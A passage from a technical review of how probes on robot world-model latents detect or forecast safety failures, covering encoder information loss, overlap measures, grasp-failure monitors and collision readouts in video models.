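| The information sits in the history, not in the frame | The same linear probe on the latent state | The latent state scores clearly higher than the embedding |
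| The encoder dropped the information | Second encoder trained on the same images | The second encoder makes the label predictable |
| The observation lacks the information | Extra sensor | The sensor raises the score, and no second encoder on the old images does |

The rows are in order of increasing effort. The first three tests take minutes on existing recordings, while a second encoder must be trained and a new sensor requires new recordings.

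### Too few labels

To draw a learning curve, a researcher keeps the test trajectories fixed and fits the probe on, say, 4, 8, 16 and 32 training trajectories, choosing the penalty again each time. Repeating this with different random sets of training trajectories shows how noisy the curve is.

The training loss helps to estimate how much more labels would bring. Take an unpenalised logistic regression with p parameters and n independent examples, where n is much larger than p and the true log-odds are linear. Statistical theory then gives

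held-out loss ≈ L* + p/(2n), training loss ≈ L* − p/(2n)

where L* is the loss of the best linear probe. The two curves approach L* from above and below, so their midpoint is an estimate of it. With 385 parameters and 3,850 independent examples, p/(2n) is 0.05 nats. If 10% of the examples are unsafe, the label entropy is 0.325 nats, and the shortage of labels costs the probe about 0.15 of its information score. Ten times as many examples would reduce the cost to 0.015. A penalty also reduces it, but frames from one recording are worth far fewer independent examples than their number suggests. If the two curves have already met at a high loss, more labels won't help.

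In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that their safety filters mostly did worse on DINOv2's patch vectors, joined into one vector of about 75,000 entries, than on its class token. They suggested that the longer vector needs more data and a larger model, but they didn't plot a learning curve. A failure classifier showed the opposite order on one of their tasks, in which a humanoid robot must not touch a bowl with its hand. With the vision network frozen, the classifier's output correlated at 0.77 with the collision labels when it used the patch vectors and at 0.45 when it used the class token. Only a learning curve for each input could show whether data was the problem.

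### Information that a flat boundary misses

Suppose one entry of an embedding is exactly the tilt of a bottle, and the bottle spills beyond 40° to either side. If the bottle tilts equally often in both directions in the recordings, the unsafe frames lie at both extremes of this entry, and the best linear probe on it outputs the base rate for every frame. A probe with a hidden layer of two units can separate the unsafe frames from the safe ones, because it can place one boundary at each end.

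In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) deliberately produced this situation in CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole. They passed the true state through an invertible nonlinear transformation, which cannot destroy information. Linear probes then recovered the state poorly, while nonlinear probes recovered it perfectly.

Trained encoders show the same effect more mildly, often for angles. A common test case is *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a small world model trained from pixels to predict its own next embedding. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) reports that, on this model's embeddings of a block-pushing task, linear predictions of the block's angle had a correlation of 0.902 with the truth and nonlinear ones 0.989. For a model that takes point clouds as input, *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026)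 reports correlations of 0.657 for linear predictions and 0.962 for nonlinear ones. In a navigation task with two rooms, *Delta-JEPA* (2026) reports that one encoder had a squared error of 0.179 with a linear probe and 0.006 with a nonlinear one.

The choice of probe can reverse a comparison between encoders. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) presents a variant of LeWorldModel and compares it with the original. A linear probe predicts the block's angle less accurately from the variant than from the original, but a nonlinear probe predicts it more accurately from the variant.

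A nonlinear probe can also score low because of how it was trained. In *Reperesentation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026), a linear probe on DINO-WM's vectors explained 93% of the variance in the block's horizontal position, while a small network on the same vectors explained 78%. The linear probe could read the position, so the network's lower score reflects its training. A low nonlinear score is therefore evidence of missing information only if it at least matches the linear score. Adding the linear probe's logit to the network's output means the network only has to learn to improve on the linear probe. If the nonlinear probe then scores higher than the linear one, a control task shows how much of the gain could come from the network's extra capacity.

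### Information in the history

A single image doesn't show whether a ball is rolling towards a wall or away from it. Tabbara and colleagues note that a latent state needs several past frames or a recurrent memory to capture speed, unless the robot measures speed directly. To test whether missing history explains a low score, the same linear probe can be fitted to the current embedding, to the last few embeddings joined together, and to the full latent state. A recurrent state also contains past actions, so a higher score there may come from the operator's commands. A probe on the action history alone checks for this.

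A fair comparison between the two kinds of vector requires the same probe on both. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), the revised version of the wax and rice paper, reports results for both on the simulated hot-plate vehicle. The linear probe on a single colour image had a balanced accuracy of 0.738. The filter's own classifier, applied to the latent state after five steps of history, reached about 0.91, calculated from the published error shares. Memory may explain some of this difference, but the classifier is also nonlinear, and its loss gives both classes equal weight, which by itself tends to raise balanced accuracy.

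Memory also doesn't guarantee that the latent state captures motion well. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider fitted nonlinear probes to the frozen latents of three world models, including DreamerV3, on three simple simulated tasks. As a percentage of the error with shuffled targets, the probes' error was mostly between 0 and 7% for positions and between 3 and 22% for velocities. Velocity errors were clearly higher for models trained on images than for those given the true state. A probe for a hazard that depends on speed may therefore score low even when it has access to the model's memory.

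### Sensor or encoder

If none of these refits raises the score, either the images lack the information or the encoder dropped it. A world model's encoder can drop important information without raising the training loss. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a linear system whose state has two parts. The unstable part x_u grows unless a controller corrects it, and the stable part x_s evolves unaffected by x_u. An encoder that keeps only x_s can predict its next latent perfectly from the current latent and the action. The training loss also has a term that stops the encoder from mapping every image to the same point, but this term only requires the latents to be distributed like a standard Gaussian. If x_s is Gaussian, the encoder can meet this requirement by rescaling it. Both terms are then at their minimum,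 although the latent contains no information about x_u.

The proof shows that the loss permits such an encoder, but training may not produce one. In simulated pole balancing with encoders trained on this loss, a linear controller failed in every trial, while a planner that searched over action sequences succeeded in every trial. Those encoders must therefore have kept much of the information needed to balance the pole.

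A low prediction error in the latent dynamics model does not show that the latent has kept the information safety depends on, either. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) trained 30 pairs of small encoders on a cart with a pole, where safety depends on the cart's position on its track. One encoder in each pair had an extra loss for predicting that position linearly from the latent. On new runs, linear predictions of the position were off by 13.9 cm without the extra loss and 0.6 cm with it. Yet the dynamics model's prediction error was no lower with the extra loss. It averaged 1.29 with the loss and 0.96 without it, a difference that could be chance. The encoders received the true state as input, so camera quality did not affect these results.

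Trying a second encoder on the same images tests whether the first one is causing the low score. In Tabbara and colleagues' simulated car-following task, the output of a failure classifier on DINOv2's frozen class token had a correlation of only 0.24 with the simulator's ground truth. Fine-tuning the vision network on the failure labels raised the correlation to 0.60, and a different frozen network, VC-1, reached 0.56. The comparison with VC-1 was enough to show that the images evidently contained more information about the failures than DINOv2's class token did.

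If the second encoder also fails, the cause is still unknown. Fine-tuning lowered VC-1's correlation to 0.43, and on the humanoid task a network trained from scratch on the labels reached 0.49, well below the frozen patch vectors. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* reports a case in which testing only two encoders would have led to the wrong conclusion. Linear and nonlinear probes on LeWorldModel and DINO-WM all explained less than half of the variance in one component of a gripper's rotation, while a linear probe on each of two other encoders explained about 99%.

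Adding a sensor raises the score both when the camera never recorded the information and when the encoder discarded it, so telling these causes apart also requires testing the second encoder. The higher wax score with infrared therefore doesn't show by itself that the colour images lack temperature information. Better evidence is that the colour encoder scored low even though it had learned from safety labels, as did a colour encoder trained to reconstruct infrared images.

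### A block in a maze

In the maze study, Mootz and colleagues built a case in which the cause of a low score can be identified. A planner steers a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze, and in each episode a block occupies one of the seven free cells at random. The encoders receive the current and previous camera images and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images show the block. Each action consists of five pushes, and when the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes instead.

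The study compares three designs that use the safety labels in different places:

- **A classifier on the planner's latent.** The world model trains without safety labels, and its latent has 192 entries.
- **Labels in the world model's loss.** The architecture is the same, but the world model also learns to predict the safety label from its latent and the action.
- **A separate safety encoder.** The world model stays unchanged, and a second encoder learns from the safety labels and a braking time. Its latent has 20 entries, of which 16 come from the images and four are the ball's position and velocity.

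Mootz and colleagues then trained the same kind of classifier on each latent. The classifier is a small network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and it also receives the action. Because it is nonlinear, if it fails on a latent, that is stronger evidence that the latent lacks the information than if a linear probe failed. The researchers set each filter's threshold by conformal calibration on held-out hazards, so that all three filters accept about 2% of hazards and differ mainly in how many safe actions they refuse.

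The test for the block alone used 600 scene pairs. The two scenes in each pair have the same ball position, velocity and action and differ only in where the block stands, which makes the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The test measured the distance between the two latents of a pair, relative to the distance between the latents of hazard scenes from different pairs. A filter separates a pair if it rejects the action in the hazardous scene and accepts it in the safe one.

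| | Planner's latent | Labels in world model's loss | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median distance within a pair, relative to between pairs | 0.000012 | 0.011 | 0.88 |
| Pairs separated by the filter | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Accepted share of hazards caused by the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Refused share of safe actions | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |

Moving the block changes the safety encoder's latent almost as much as switching to a different scene, but has almost no effect on the planner's latent. The filter on the planner's latent made the same decision for both scenes in all 600 pairs, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116.

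The planner's encoder must have dropped the block, since the other four causes don't fit this failure. The safety encoder detected the block in the same images, so the images contained the information. The block is visible in the current image, so longer memory wasn't needed. The classifiers were nonlinear, so the failure wasn't due to a linear readout. All three designs used the same 96,000 labelled training transitions, so a difference in the amount of labelled data can't explain it.

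The world model's training objective may explain this. The model comes from Toso and colleagues, who added a loss for reconstructing the actions from the first and last latent of a sequence. They prove that, for linear systems, perfect reconstruction forces the encoder to keep every direction of the state that actions can influence. No action moves the block, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the encoder keeps it, and keeping it lowers the prediction loss only to the extent that the block affects the ball's motion.

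The poor result for labels in the world model's loss is harder to interpret. Mootz and colleagues trained this design and the planner's latent once each, in one environment and with one world model, so another run or a larger weight on the safety loss might have kept the block. They trained the safety encoder with three seeds, but it is a convolutional network and the other two are transformers, so some of its advantage may come from its architecture. Training the transformer on the safety labels alone would separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training loss.

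They also ran the planner with each filter. In the 109 episodes with a reachable goal, it reached the goal 72% of the time without a filter, 39% with the filter on its own latent, 32% with the jointly trained latent and 72% with the safety encoder. Over all 150 episodes, the safety encoder's filter cut wall contacts from 37% to 6% and block contacts from 11% to 1%. The other two filters cut wall contacts to at most 1%, but largely because they stopped the ball before it got far.

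### States that share a latent

If two states have the same latent z, no classifier can separate them, however large it is, because it receives the same input (z, u) for any given action u. If u is hazardous in one state and safe in the other, the classifier will mislabel one of them.

The sensor can also lose information before the encoder runs. If two states produce the same observation, every encoder gives them the same latent, so a second encoder can recover only information that is in the observation and that the first one dropped. Comparing a pair of scenes can show whether the encoder or the sensor is at fault. If the two images differ but the latents don't, the encoder is at fault. If the images are identical, as they would be for a full and an empty opaque bottle before any rice falls, only another sensor can help.

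Remembering past latents doesn't always help either. Mootz and colleagues' cart-pole paper considers an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity. Without friction, neither depends on the cart's position or speed. They ran the system twice from the same pole angle, once with the cart at rest in the middle of the track and once 1.5 m off centre and moving outwards. The latents were identical throughout, but the carts crossed opposite ends of the track, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds respectively.

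If the hidden quantity has even a slight effect on the latent, it becomes recoverable in principle. Suppose a latent z changes at the rate

dz/dt = u + c·x

where u is the known action and x the hidden quantity. Then x = (dz/dt − u)/c. With c = 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the measured rate becomes an error of 0.1 in x, and the smaller c is, the more the noise grows. The planner's latent in the maze is close to this limit. Its within-pair distances are not exactly zero, but a classifier would have to pick up differences about 80,000 times smaller than those between ordinary scenes. The trained classifier's scores differed by at most 0.00016 within a pair, and noise from a real camera would probably swamp such a signal.

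### The overlap

Scene pairs need a simulator or a carefully staged scene. For ordinary logged data, Mootz and colleagues propose measuring overlap. They group similar transitions into cells, because two logged transitions almost never have exactly the same continuous latent. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazardous one. In the maze, they use k-means to sort the latents into 100 clusters and divide the actions into nine bins, which gives 900 cells.

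Suppose one cell holds 40 safe transitions and no hazards, a second holds 50 safe transitions and one hazard, and a third holds 10 safe transitions and 30 hazards. The overlap is (50 + 10)/100 = 0.60.

The overlap is also the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter can refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts no logged hazard. Let cell j hold aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards. The filter must refuse every cell with bⱼ ≥ 1, including its aⱼ safe transitions. The sum of aⱼ over these cells, divided by the total number of safe transitions, is the overlap. A filter that refuses only these cells reaches this minimum.

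The table gives the overlap for three numbers of latent groups, with ranges over repeated clusterings.

| Latent groups | Planner's latent | Labels in world model's loss | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52–0.54 |
| 100 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| 200 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.78–0.81 | 0.37 |

Smaller cells lower the overlap for every latent. Even a useless latent would have an overlap of 0 if each cell held one transition, and a perfect one would have an overlap of 1 if there were only one cell. The overlap is therefore meaningful only in comparisons that use the same data and the same number of cells. A single hazard can also change it considerably. In the three-cell example, a filter that accepted the one hazard in the second cell would refuse only 10% of the safe transitions instead of 60%.

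The overlap is also not a lower limit for a trained classifier, because a classifier can make different decisions within a cell. On the planner's latent, the calibrated filter refused only 30.2% of safe actions despite an overlap of 0.96. K-means groups latents by their overall distance, so information that accounts for little of that distance has little effect on the cells. The overlap is best read as a measure of how closely a latent's geometry follows the boundary between safe and unsafe at a stated resolution.

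### Why the true state did worse than the safety latent

Mootz and colleagues also trained the same kind of classifier on the full true state, which includes the ball's position and velocity and the block's position. At the same threshold setting, the filter using this classifier blocked 25.9% of safe actions, compared with 16.1% for the filter using the safety latent.

The simulator is deterministic, so the true state and the action determine exactly whether a contact follows. The safety latent therefore cannot contain more information about the outcome than the true state does, and an ideal classifier on the true state would refuse no safe actions. The small classifier does better on the safety latent because the safety encoder learned to do much of the computation during training, which leaves less for the classifier to learn.

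A classifier given only the ball's position and velocity refused 55.6% of safe actions, while one given the planner's latent refused 30.2%. The latent contains almost nothing about the block, and because the walls never move, the ball's position and velocity already determine every hazard that doesn't involve the block. The encoder must therefore have put much the same information into a form that the classifier could use more easily.

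So even a nonlinear classifier can score poorly when its input contains the information it needs, and the score of a classifier trained on the true state is not a reliable upper limit on what an encoder could achieve. The size of the difference in refusal rates is less certain. All encoders and classifiers were trained on an earlier version of the labels that ignored contacts during the pushes, while the evaluation counted them, and this mismatch may have raised every refusal rate. The difference also depends on the threshold. When the filters are allowed to accept 20% of hazards, refusal rates are only 4 or 5% for the true state and all three latents. In the runs with the planner, the filter on the true state did slightly better than the safety encoder's filter, with 74% of goals reached and half as many wall contacts.

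## Probing predicted states to forecast failure

A probe that can detect a spill may be unable to predict one. On the rice task, the linear probe on colour images scored 0.962 for the present label, because spilled grains are easy to see. But a safety filter has to decide before the first grain falls, when a full bottle and an empty one look the same on camera. The filter therefore needs information about future states. The world model predicts the states that would follow from the planned actions, and a classifier scores them.

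### The rice forecasts

Kim and colleagues tested such forecasts in 50 trials with a filled bottle and a policy they had trained to spill. At each decision, the policy proposed 16 timesteps of motion, and the world model predicted the resulting states. A failure classifier estimated the probability of a spill for each predicted state, and the highest probability was used as the forecast. The robot then carried out the first half of the motion and planned again. No filter intervened, so the researchers could compare every forecast with the outcome.

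The colour-only model gave a probability of a spill below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that then caused one. The model with touch did this for one such sequence.

The classifier is a nonlinear network trained on rollouts. For each training example, the world model received three frames and predicted the next 13 steps without further images. The touch reading stayed fixed during the rollout because later readings could have leaked the outcome. The low forecasts therefore can't be due to a linear boundary or to training the classifier only on encoded images.

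Kim and colleagues call the colour-only model miscalibrated and overly optimistic. The trials don't establish this, because they used only full bottles and the comparison includes only sequences that ended in a spill. Suppose half of all bottles are full and the rest are empty, and a full bottle is equally likely to spill during each of four successive stretches of the tilt. A forecaster that can't distinguish full bottles from empty ones should give a spill in the first stretch a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. As long as nothing spills, the correct probabilities for the next three stretches are 0.143, 0.167 and 0.2. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, yet it gives three quarters of all spills a probability below 0.2. If it could detect that a bottle was full, the correct probabilities for the four stretches would be 0.25, 0.33, 0.5 and 1.

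When the contents are hidden, we should therefore expect even a good classifier to give low forecasts before real spills. To test calibration, one would collect all sequences with a forecast of around 0.15, with full and empty bottles in the same proportion as in training, and count how many ended in a spill.

The usual aggregate evaluation barely shows the difference between the two models. On held-out recordings, the classifier's F1 on 16-step rollouts was 0.988 for the colour-only model and 0.991 for the model with touch, with "safe" as the positive class. Both models caught about 94% of the failures. Calculating from the published shares, the two models disagreed on only about 0.8% of the cases, and the model with touch was right in 75% of those.

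The recordings probably contain many rollouts that need no foresight. If rice is already on the table in the last observed frame, the model only has to predict that it will stay there to be credited with predicting a failure. A stricter test would keep only rollouts that start from a safe frame and include a tilt steep enough to empty a full bottle.

### Scoring a grasp before the gripper closes

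Images taken before contact may reveal much more about whether a grasp will succeed than about what a bottle contains, because a gripper that is about to miss a cup is usually already off-centre. *ContactGuard* tests whether a linear probe can use this information on a two-armed robot that grasps a cup, a box, a pencil or a towel.

An imitation policy controls the arms with short sequences of joint commands. When a sequence contains a command to close the gripper, the monitor runs half a second before the planned closure. It encodes the last three camera frames with a frozen DINOv2 network and uses the policy's commands to predict the latents for the next 30 steps. At 30 steps a second, the last predicted latent describes the scene half a second after the gripper closes. A logistic probe turns this latent into a failure score. The computation takes about 22 milliseconds on a desktop graphics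 card, which is less than one control step.

The predictor is a small transformer, trained without success labels on recordings of the policy and of human operators. Its loss is the sum of two squared errors. The first is the error in predicting the next latent from real preceding latents. The second is the error in free-running rollouts, in which the predictor receives its own output, measured at nine distances up to 30 steps. This second error trains the predictor for the kind of rollout that the monitor needs. Success labels are used only to fit the probe, with roughly 250 attempts per task.

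The main test used 50 new live attempts per task. When the monitor raised an alarm, the robot paused for five seconds with its gripper open and then finished the attempt. This gave every attempt an outcome, including those the monitor would otherwise have stopped. The table shows the AUCs.

| Input to the readout | Cup | Box | Pencil | Towel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current latent, linear | 0.829 | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.862 |
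| Current latent and planned actions, linear | 0.875 | 0.963 | 0.833 | 0.898 |
| Same inputs, small nonlinear network | 0.866 | 0.943 | 0.844 | 0.787 |
| Same inputs, large nonlinear network | 0.870 | 0.815 | 0.799 | 0.798 |
| Predicted latent, linear | 0.960 | 0.966 | 0.930 | 0.904 |

The predicted latent has the highest AUC on every task, but its leads on the box and towel tasks are so small that they should be read as ties. The box attempts form 616 pairs of one failed and one successful attempt, and a lead of 0.003 over the linear probe with actions amounts to ranking two more pairs correctly. On the towel, the lead of 0.006 amounts to four pairs out of 625.

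To judge the larger gaps, we need the standard error of each AUC, which the usual approximation puts between 0.03 and 0.06 in the linear rows. All probes scored the same attempts, so part of the error cancels when we compare two probes. The figures below assume that the errors in their AUCs have a correlation between 0 and 0.5.

- **Against the current latent,** the gaps on the cup (0.131) and the box (0.123) are about 1.9 to 2.6 standard errors and probably real. The pencil gap (0.097) is 1.3 to 1.8, and the towel gap (0.042) is less than one. Averaged over the four tasks, the gap is about three standard errors or more, which is fairly good evidence.
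- **Against the linear probe with actions,** the gaps on the cup (0.085) and the pencil (0.097) are 1.3 to 1.9 standard errors. The average over all tasks is 1.6 to 2.2. Fifty attempts per task can't settle whether the rollout beats this simpler probe.

With thresholds set on validation data, the monitor flagged 82 of the 94 grasps that failed and 13 of the 106 that succeeded. The linear probe with actions flagged 66 of the failures and 20 of the successes. Part of this difference comes from the thresholds. On the towel, the two probes rank attempts almost equally well, but the linear probe caught 13 of 25 failures and the monitor caught 19. The monitor's thresholds range from 0.022 for the box to 0.613 for the towel, so its output can't be read as a probability comparable across tasks.

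*ContactGuard* also compares detectors that are trained only on successful attempts and flag any that look unusual. On the box, two of these had AUCs of 0.284 and 0.326, well below chance, because unusual attempts succeeded more often than ordinary ones.

### Does the monitor respond to the planned action?

A probe could score well by recognising difficult scenes and ignoring the commands. To check this, *ContactGuard* keeps the images of successful attempts and replaces their commands with those of a randomly chosen failed attempt at the same task. The predicted failure probability generally rose. A variant that receives no commands necessarily gave the same output before and after the swap.

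The swap shows that the score depends on the commands, but not how. The monitor may have predicted that these commands would miss this cup, or commands from failed attempts may share some feature, such as a hesitant approach, that raises the score in any scene. Swapping in commands from a successful attempt in which the cup was in another place would help distinguish these explanations. The score should rise if the model relates the motion to the scene, and stay low if it only responds to motion typical of failed attempts. A probe on the commands alone would also help distinguish them.

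Another test repeats the first command for the whole second, so the gripper stays open. The grasp is then bound to fail, but the effect on the score varied by task. The gripper closed in every labelled attempt, so the probe had no examples of this kind of failure. This suggests that the monitor is reliable only for commands similar to those the policy normally issues.

Adding the robot's joint positions and efforts to the world model lowered the AUC on all four tasks. The extra input can't have removed information about the outcome, but it may have made the probe harder to train with so few labels, because the network mixed it into the image latent through layers that stayed at their random initial values.

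### Why a rollout adds no information

Let Z stand for the three past latents, A for the 30 planned commands and Y for the outcome of the grasp. The predictor computes

Ẑ = F(Z, A)

where F is fixed once training ends. The data processing inequality then gives

I(Y; Ẑ) ≤ I(Y; Z, A)

The predicted latent Ẑ cannot carry more information about the outcome Y than the inputs Z and A from which the model computed it. Appending Ẑ to those inputs adds no information, since I(Y; Z, A, Ẑ) = I(Y; Z, A). The same limit applies to a model that samples its rollouts, because its random numbers are unrelated to the outcome.

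The predictor contributes the function F, which it learned from many trajectories that the probe was not trained on. Those unlabelled recordings show how cups and grippers generally move, but not whether this particular cup is 2 cm to the left, so that evidence has to come from Z and A.

F can make the outcome linearly readable. Let o be the sideways position of the cup and g the position where the planned commands take the gripper, and let each be −1 or +1 with equal probability. The grasp succeeds if they match. As in the earlier example of an embedding with two entries, no linear probe on o and g gets all four combinations right, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy always outputs 0.5. Now suppose the world model predicts the scene after the gripper closes. If one entry of the predicted latent is +1 when the cup is between the fingers and −1 when it isn't, a linear probe needs only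 a single weight on that entry to predict success. The model can learn from unlabelled recordings to compute this entry, since a held cup and a missed cup look different.

The rollout can raise the usable information, I_V, for linear probes while ordinary mutual information stays the same or falls. A large enough network on the original inputs could learn the same computation, but it would have to do so from the 250 labelled attempts. The nonlinear networks in the table could have learned it this way, but they did no better than the linear probe on most tasks. This result is consistent with both the readability explanation and overfitting.

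The comparison in *ContactGuard* is an imperfect test of readability because the rollout starts from three frames, which gives it evidence about motion that the direct probes lack with only one. The direct linear probe is also at a disadvantage because it has more weights to fit. If each command has one entry for each of the robot's 14 joints, it must fit 804 weights, compared with 384 for the probe on the predicted latent. A fairer comparison would give the direct probe all three latents and a compressed version of the commands.

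The inequality also explains why the two tasks differ. In the rice task, the colour images before a spill don't show the bottle's contents, so no predictor trained on them can forecast reliably, however accurate its dynamics are. The high AUCs for grasps show that the images and commands half a second before closure already contained most of what decided the outcome.

### How a rollout loses information

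F can also discard information, and the prediction loss affects how. Suppose that for given inputs the grasp fails with probability q, and that the future latent is z₁ after a failure and z₀ after a success. The single prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average

ẑ = q z₁ + (1 − q) z₀

When a predicted state is the average of the encoded failure and success states, weighted by their probabilities q and 1 − q, a linear probe's logit on it is q s₁ + (1 − q) s₀, where s₁ and s₀ are its logits on failure and success. For example, a probe fitted to encoded images of finished grasps might have logits of +6 for failure and −6 for success. If the true risk of failure is 0.3, the probe's logit on the average is −2.4, so it outputs a probability of 0.08. If the true risk is 0.7, it outputs 0.92. The probe overstates the probability of the more likely outcome, so it understates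 the risk of rare failures.

A probe for forecasting should therefore be fitted to predicted latents, as in *ContactGuard* and the rice study. It can then learn how far a moderate risk shifts the prediction. The rollouts used for fitting must also be the same length as those at run time, since longer rollouts are usually more blurred.

Absolute error does worse in this example because it is minimised by the median of each entry. For any q below one half, the prediction is exactly z₀, so it is the same for a risk of 0.3 as for no risk. Real futures vary continuously, so less information will be lost, but a model trained with absolute error may still predict success for a grasp that often fails.

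### Labels for whole trajectories

In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply predicted latents to tasks that last far longer than a grasp. Their world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, combines an encoder trained on internet video with a predictor that takes robot actions as input. They freeze the encoder and train the predictor from scratch for each benchmark, with absolute error as the loss. At each decision, the predictor receives recent images and the policy's next commands. A failure detector then receives the average of the predictor's output patches, a vector of 1,408 entries.

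The only labels are the final outcomes, and each step gets the label of its attempt. The main detector is a small transformer that takes all predicted latents up to the current step. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network that scores each step separately. An attempt's score is the highest score across its steps.

Success rates differ widely between tasks, which makes the AUCs hard to interpret. On LIBERO-Long, a simulated tabletop benchmark, the policy completed one task in 50 of 50 attempts and another in 1 of 50, so a detector could score well just by recognising the task. The second column of the table gives the AUC such a detector would get, calculated from the published success rates.

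| Setting | Task recognition alone | Single-step network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long (simulated) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| ManiSkill-Long (simulated) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K (simulated) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| ReactorX arm, ACT policy | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| ReactorX arm, π0.5 policy | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| ReactorX arm, SmolVLA policy | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

On LIBERO-Long, a method that only recognized the task would nearly match the transformer, so the 0.89 is very weak evidence of forecasting. The result for the ReactorX arm with the π0.5 policy is much better evidence. The three tasks there failed about equally often, and each attempt lasted 14 decisions, so neither the task nor the length of the attempt can explain an AUC of 0.87. The best rival method scored 0.78. But only about 23 of the 120 attempts succeeded, so both figures are uncertain.

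The single-step network was close to chance on the real arm. Zhang and colleagues conclude that monitoring needs a detector that uses the whole sequence. This is plausible, since an object on the table can mean a missed grasp or a finished placement, depending on what came before. But the labelling also puts the single-step network at a disadvantage, because similar early frames get opposite labels. With the ACT policy, its AUC rounded to 0.50 in all three test groups, which suggests that it gave every attempt nearly the same score. If so, the network failed to train, and its result is weak evidence about what the latents contain.

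Detectors sometimes transferred between policies. One trained on π0.5 attempts reached an AUC of 0.94 on ACT attempts, but one trained on ACT attempts reached 0.56 on π0.5 attempts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 often recovers from a missed grasp and ACT rarely does, so a detector trained on ACT classifies the recovery as a failure. If this is right, the ACT detector learned which situations ACT fails to recover from, and its forecasts hold only for policies that behave similarly.

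In another transfer test, a detector trained on one policy's LIBERO-Long attempts had an AUC of 0.64 on another policy's attempts but a balanced accuracy of 0.90. With a single fixed threshold on the highest score, a balanced accuracy of 0.90 would require an AUC of at least 0.80. The alarm threshold in *Foresight* varies with time, so it must have contributed a good deal to the balanced accuracy. It may have done so by making the alarm depend partly on elapsed time, since failed attempts often run longer.

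None of these AUCs measures how early a warning comes. The score is the maximum over the whole attempt, so a detector gets full credit even if it flags a dropped book only after the book has hit the table. For a safety filter, the score should include only the steps before the failure. The grasp study does this by stopping half a second before contact.

### Contact in a video model's hidden states

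A rollout may also mispredict the very event that matters for safety. *Non-penetrating World Models* (Dai, Wu et al., 2026) studies models that generate video while a user steers a camera through a scene. When the user steers into a wall, these models often show the camera passing through it. In LingBot-World 2.0, the camera passed through an obstacle, or the obstacle vanished, on 89 of 100 test routes. A collision probe applied to the generated frames would presumably detect no collision.

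In these models, a separate network compresses images into codes, and a large transformer generates new codes in chunks, which last 0.75 seconds in LingBot-World. Dai and colleagues froze the transformer and trained a readout on its hidden states to predict whether a proposed camera motion would cause a collision. The labels come from a game engine, which moves a disc of 25 cm radius along the proposed path and measures the clearance. The readout has fewer than two million parameters, but it is an attention network, so it can do more computation than a linear probe.

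The readout predicted contact well at short range but not 1.5 seconds ahead. On eight scenes kept out of training, its AUC was about 0.96 for the chunk that the model was about to generate and about 0.83 for contact one chunk later. The better of two baselines that used only the chunk's position in the video scored 0.69 and 0.64, respectively. Two chunks ahead, the readout scored between 0.64 and 0.67, below the baseline's 0.69. Each of the later figures is based on fewer than 60 unsafe cases.

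A readout like this could look better at forecasting than it is if later frames leaked into its input. To rule this out, Dai and colleagues replaced all real frames from some point onward with frames from another route. Every score up to that point stayed bit-for-bit identical, and every later score changed. The test is easy to run and would suit any forecasting probe evaluated on recorded data.

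They then trained the same kind of readout on the compressed codes and on the decoded pixels. The table lists AUC and regret. Regret measures how much worse the readout's chosen motion is than the best of 34 candidates, counting both safety and closeness to the user's command. Always keeping the command gives a regret of 0.113.

| Input | AUC | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, current chunk | 0.968 | 0.055 |
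| Hidden states, previous chunk | 0.969 | 0.056 |
| Compressed codes | 0.847 | 0.110 |
| Pixels | 0.583 | 0.113 |
| Position in the video only | 0.79 | 0.126 |

The codes contain some information about contact, since a readout trained on them has a somewhat higher AUC than one that uses only the position in the video. But they hardly help to choose a better motion, while the hidden states halve the regret. A readout trained on the pixels scored below the position baseline. The model decodes the pixels from the same codes, so training that readout evidently failed.

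The inequality for rollouts applies here too. The transformer computes its hidden states from past codes, the user's command and random noise, so they can't contain more information about an obstacle than the past codes and the command do. Its training on video has turned this information into a form that a small readout can use. As with the grasps, though, the two readouts also differ in how much history they can use. The readout on codes received only the preceding chunk, while the readout on hidden states can draw on the model's memory of earlier chunks. A readout on the codes of all remembered chunks would show how much of the gap comes from the extra history and how much from the form of the information.

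A probe can distinguish a blocked path from a free one in LingBot-World's hidden states, but the camera in the generated video still goes through the wall. Dai and colleagues suggest that this happens because the training videos rarely, if ever, show an obstacle blocking a command. When they used the probe's readout to replace unsafe commands before generation, violations across six models fell from 74% to 16% on average.

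The end of a rollout isn't always the best place for a forecasting probe. It was the best place in the grasping case, where the predictor's training recordings included missed and dropped objects. If the recordings contain few failures, the predictor may predict a harmless outcome for a dangerous plan, and a probe that reads an earlier layer along with the planned action may give a better warning. Comparing readouts at several depths on held-out failures, as Pei and colleagues did, would show where the information is lost.

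## What the score says about a controller built on the same model

A controller that acts on a forecast of failure must decide when to override the robot's ordinary policy and what to do instead. A probe on the encoder tests neither decision directly. Few experiments report both a probe score and a controller's behaviour on the same model, and in those that do, a good score and good behaviour don't always occur together.

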